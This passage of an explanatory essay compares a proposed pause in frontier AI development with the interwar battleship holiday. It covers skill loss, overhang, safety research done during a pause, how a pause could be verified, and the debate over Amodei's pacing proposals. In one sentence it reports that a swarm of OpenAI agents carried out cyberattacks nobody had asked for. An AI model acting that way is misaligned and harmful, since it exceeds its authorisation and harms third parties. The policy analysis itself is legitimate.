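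AI companies can also store much of what they have made. They can copy their computer code and the numbers that make up a trained model, called weights, onto a disk and use them years later without loss. Unlike the idle armour plant at South Charleston, a paused AI lab could preserve a good part of its workforce this way, because its models now do much of the work.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a regular test of how much Claude can speed up the code that trains a small AI model, the average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April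 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a speedup of 4 times.

Claude was less good at deciding what to work on. Anthropic asked its models what they would have done next at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had already made a good choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Good judgement about research is tacit knowledge still held mostly by people, and a pause could scatter them as the treaty scattered the armour makers.

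Staff at AI companies may be losing some skills even without a pause. One Anthropic employee said they had not written any code for about five months. If a pause stopped companies from using their models, staff might have to relearn work they had handed over to them. If companies could keep using the models, staff would mainly lose skills they no longer needed. For engineering, at least, loss of skills looks like a much smaller danger for AI than it was for battleships, while overhang looks like a bigger one.

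How a pause ended would matter too. The commenter who counted the carriers thought that a war would probably end an AI pause, and that everyone would then work as fast as they could. The battleship holiday ended in rearmament, and Britain began five ships of a new class long before it finished the first and found the faults in that ship's turrets. An AI company restarting in a similar hurry could repeat that mistake even if it had lost none of its skills.

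### What safety researchers would do with the time

People who want a pause usually want to give alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend, time to catch up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or cheating. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks researchers can learn plenty from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

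The holiday suggests that extra time alone is not enough. Nelson's turrets were in service for almost seven years before the Royal Navy gave them a prolonged firing test. The American Bureau of Ordnance used its time better and began testing experimental armour plates five years before the first contract.

A pause that banned nearly all AI work would leave safety researchers, like the armour makers, with nothing to practise on. One that let them keep running and testing existing models would be more like the Bureau's experiments. Carlsmith favours the second kind. He considers alignment research the main purpose of a slowdown, and expects AI systems to do much of that research because human researchers are few and slow. The rules would then have to guarantee access to capable models and enough computing power to run them.

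Anthropic tried this in April 2026, when it gave a group of Claude agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) the open safety research question of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between what the weak supervisor could achieve alone and what the strong model achieved when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

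This could make a year of pause much more productive than a year of the battleship holiday, when nothing could replace skilled people. But research on existing models cannot reveal every fault of the next one. King George V's shell machinery jammed partly because the ship's hull twisted at sea, which designers could easily miss on land. Carlsmith prefers safety requirements that apply again at each new level of capability, with a way for developers to show that they have met them, over one long pause followed by an unrestricted race. His approach resembles the normal naval practice of sending one class to sea before building the next, which Britain gave up in 1937.

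Others think current researchers could not solve the alignment problem, however long they had. Carlsmith describes a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares to use a pause to enhance human intelligence, so that smarter people could solve it. He thinks methods that rely on changing biological brains would take more than a decade, which is about as long as the Washington treaty's original halt and much longer than he expects a pause on AI to last.

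### Who would agree to stop

Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing the most advanced AI development. It expected to slow or pause its own work if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A pause by one company would achieve much less, because it would mostly change who was ahead. A credible agreement would have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides.

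The Washington treaty dealt with most of this in advance, with dates, tonnage limits and a procedure for leaving. It was also easier to verify, because a battleship's hull stands on a slipway for years and a navy cannot easily hide it. A navy can hide the details, as Japan did with Yamato's guns and Britain tried to do with the water in Nelson's sides. Anthropic says that AI training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that the equipment has many other uses. Carlsmith thinks governments could monitor large data centres well enough for a pause of at least a few years to work, but he is much less hopeful about checking for secret research on algorithms.

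In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but did not ask for an immediate pause.

Others doubted the idea altogether. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) pointed out that three years after the first calls for a pause, humanity had survived and American unemployment was only 4.3%. This is a reasonable reply to people who predicted quick disaster, but it is weak evidence about systems that nobody has built yet. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* called the proposal an extremely complex process of arms control and argued that the race could not slow down. Lawfare, a publication on law and national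 security, considered whether competing companies could lawfully agree to pause. A private agreement among them would somewhat resemble the British warship builders' ring, and Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

Carlsmith argues that incentives may be less of an obstacle to an agreement than people assume. In a simple arms race, each side gains by building more weapons whatever the other does. He imagines two countries racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Each believes the risk of human extinction is 50% if it gets there first and 60% if its rival does, so each has a reason to race if the other is racing. But if both go slowly and the risk falls to 10%, a country that breaks away raises the risk by 40 percentage points. It may prefer to go slowly as long as its rival does. The numbers are invented, and the argument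 fails if one government does not believe in the danger. The naval powers of 1921 did not need to share a fear of extinction, because each had its own reasons to want a limit, such as Britain's debt.

Carlsmith supports serious work towards restraint but lists several ways restraint could do harm. An international body strong enough to enforce a pause could concentrate power dangerously, and democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states. He also lists overhang, by which he means built-up progress reaching a society that has not adapted to it.

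Delay does more direct harm if safe superintelligence could cure diseases or prevent other disasters. Carlsmith puts the average person's risk of dying at about 0.75% a year, and assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe from causes other than AI. He calculates that even if superintelligence removed both risks entirely, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the danger from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this reduction is easy to achieve for at least a few years of delay, though perhaps not for decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose argument Carlsmith discusses, considers only people alive today and concludes that delays of more than a few years are generally not worth it.

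*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* raises the worry that society might never lift the ban, the opposite of the worry about overhang. The naval powers extended their holiday by just over five years, but it lasted only as long as all the main powers wanted it.

### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei wants to slow AI development but not halt it. In an essay of September 2026, he cited the speed at which AI was starting to improve AI, and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and that democratic countries then coordinate limits on the pace of progress and seek agreement with authoritarian governments where possible. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable".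 His reasons were the benefits of AI, the danger of authoritarian states getting ahead, and his belief that it is possible to build AI safely.

He also proposed a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly better model to improve future ones. Anthropic promised to try a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the state of the art. It also postponed training its latest model, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The delay was to last six weeks, and Amodei said he might extend it in January if the company's progress on safety and security was not good enough, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

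Several critics thought this was far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he needs to stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with Amodei that federal safety law should be a minimum that states can exceed. But he objected that Anthropic's effort to lead on safety also pushes its competitors to race towards superintelligence.

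Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the delays. His group, the AI Futures Project, predicts that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. A 14-day period would delay it by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. Lifland thinks the last figure is slightly too low, and all the figures come from a model with very uncertain inputs.

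If it is roughly right, the company would recover more than nine-tenths of the six weeks. This is much closer to the overhang people feared in 2023 than to anything that happened to battleships. The Washington treaty also left design and testing unrestricted, but a navy with better drawings still had to wait years for its turrets and armour. An AI company that keeps doing research during a training delay can use most of the results as soon as training starts.

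Lifland therefore wants to pause AI research and development itself as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would want the United States to resume as slowly as it could without losing. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China.
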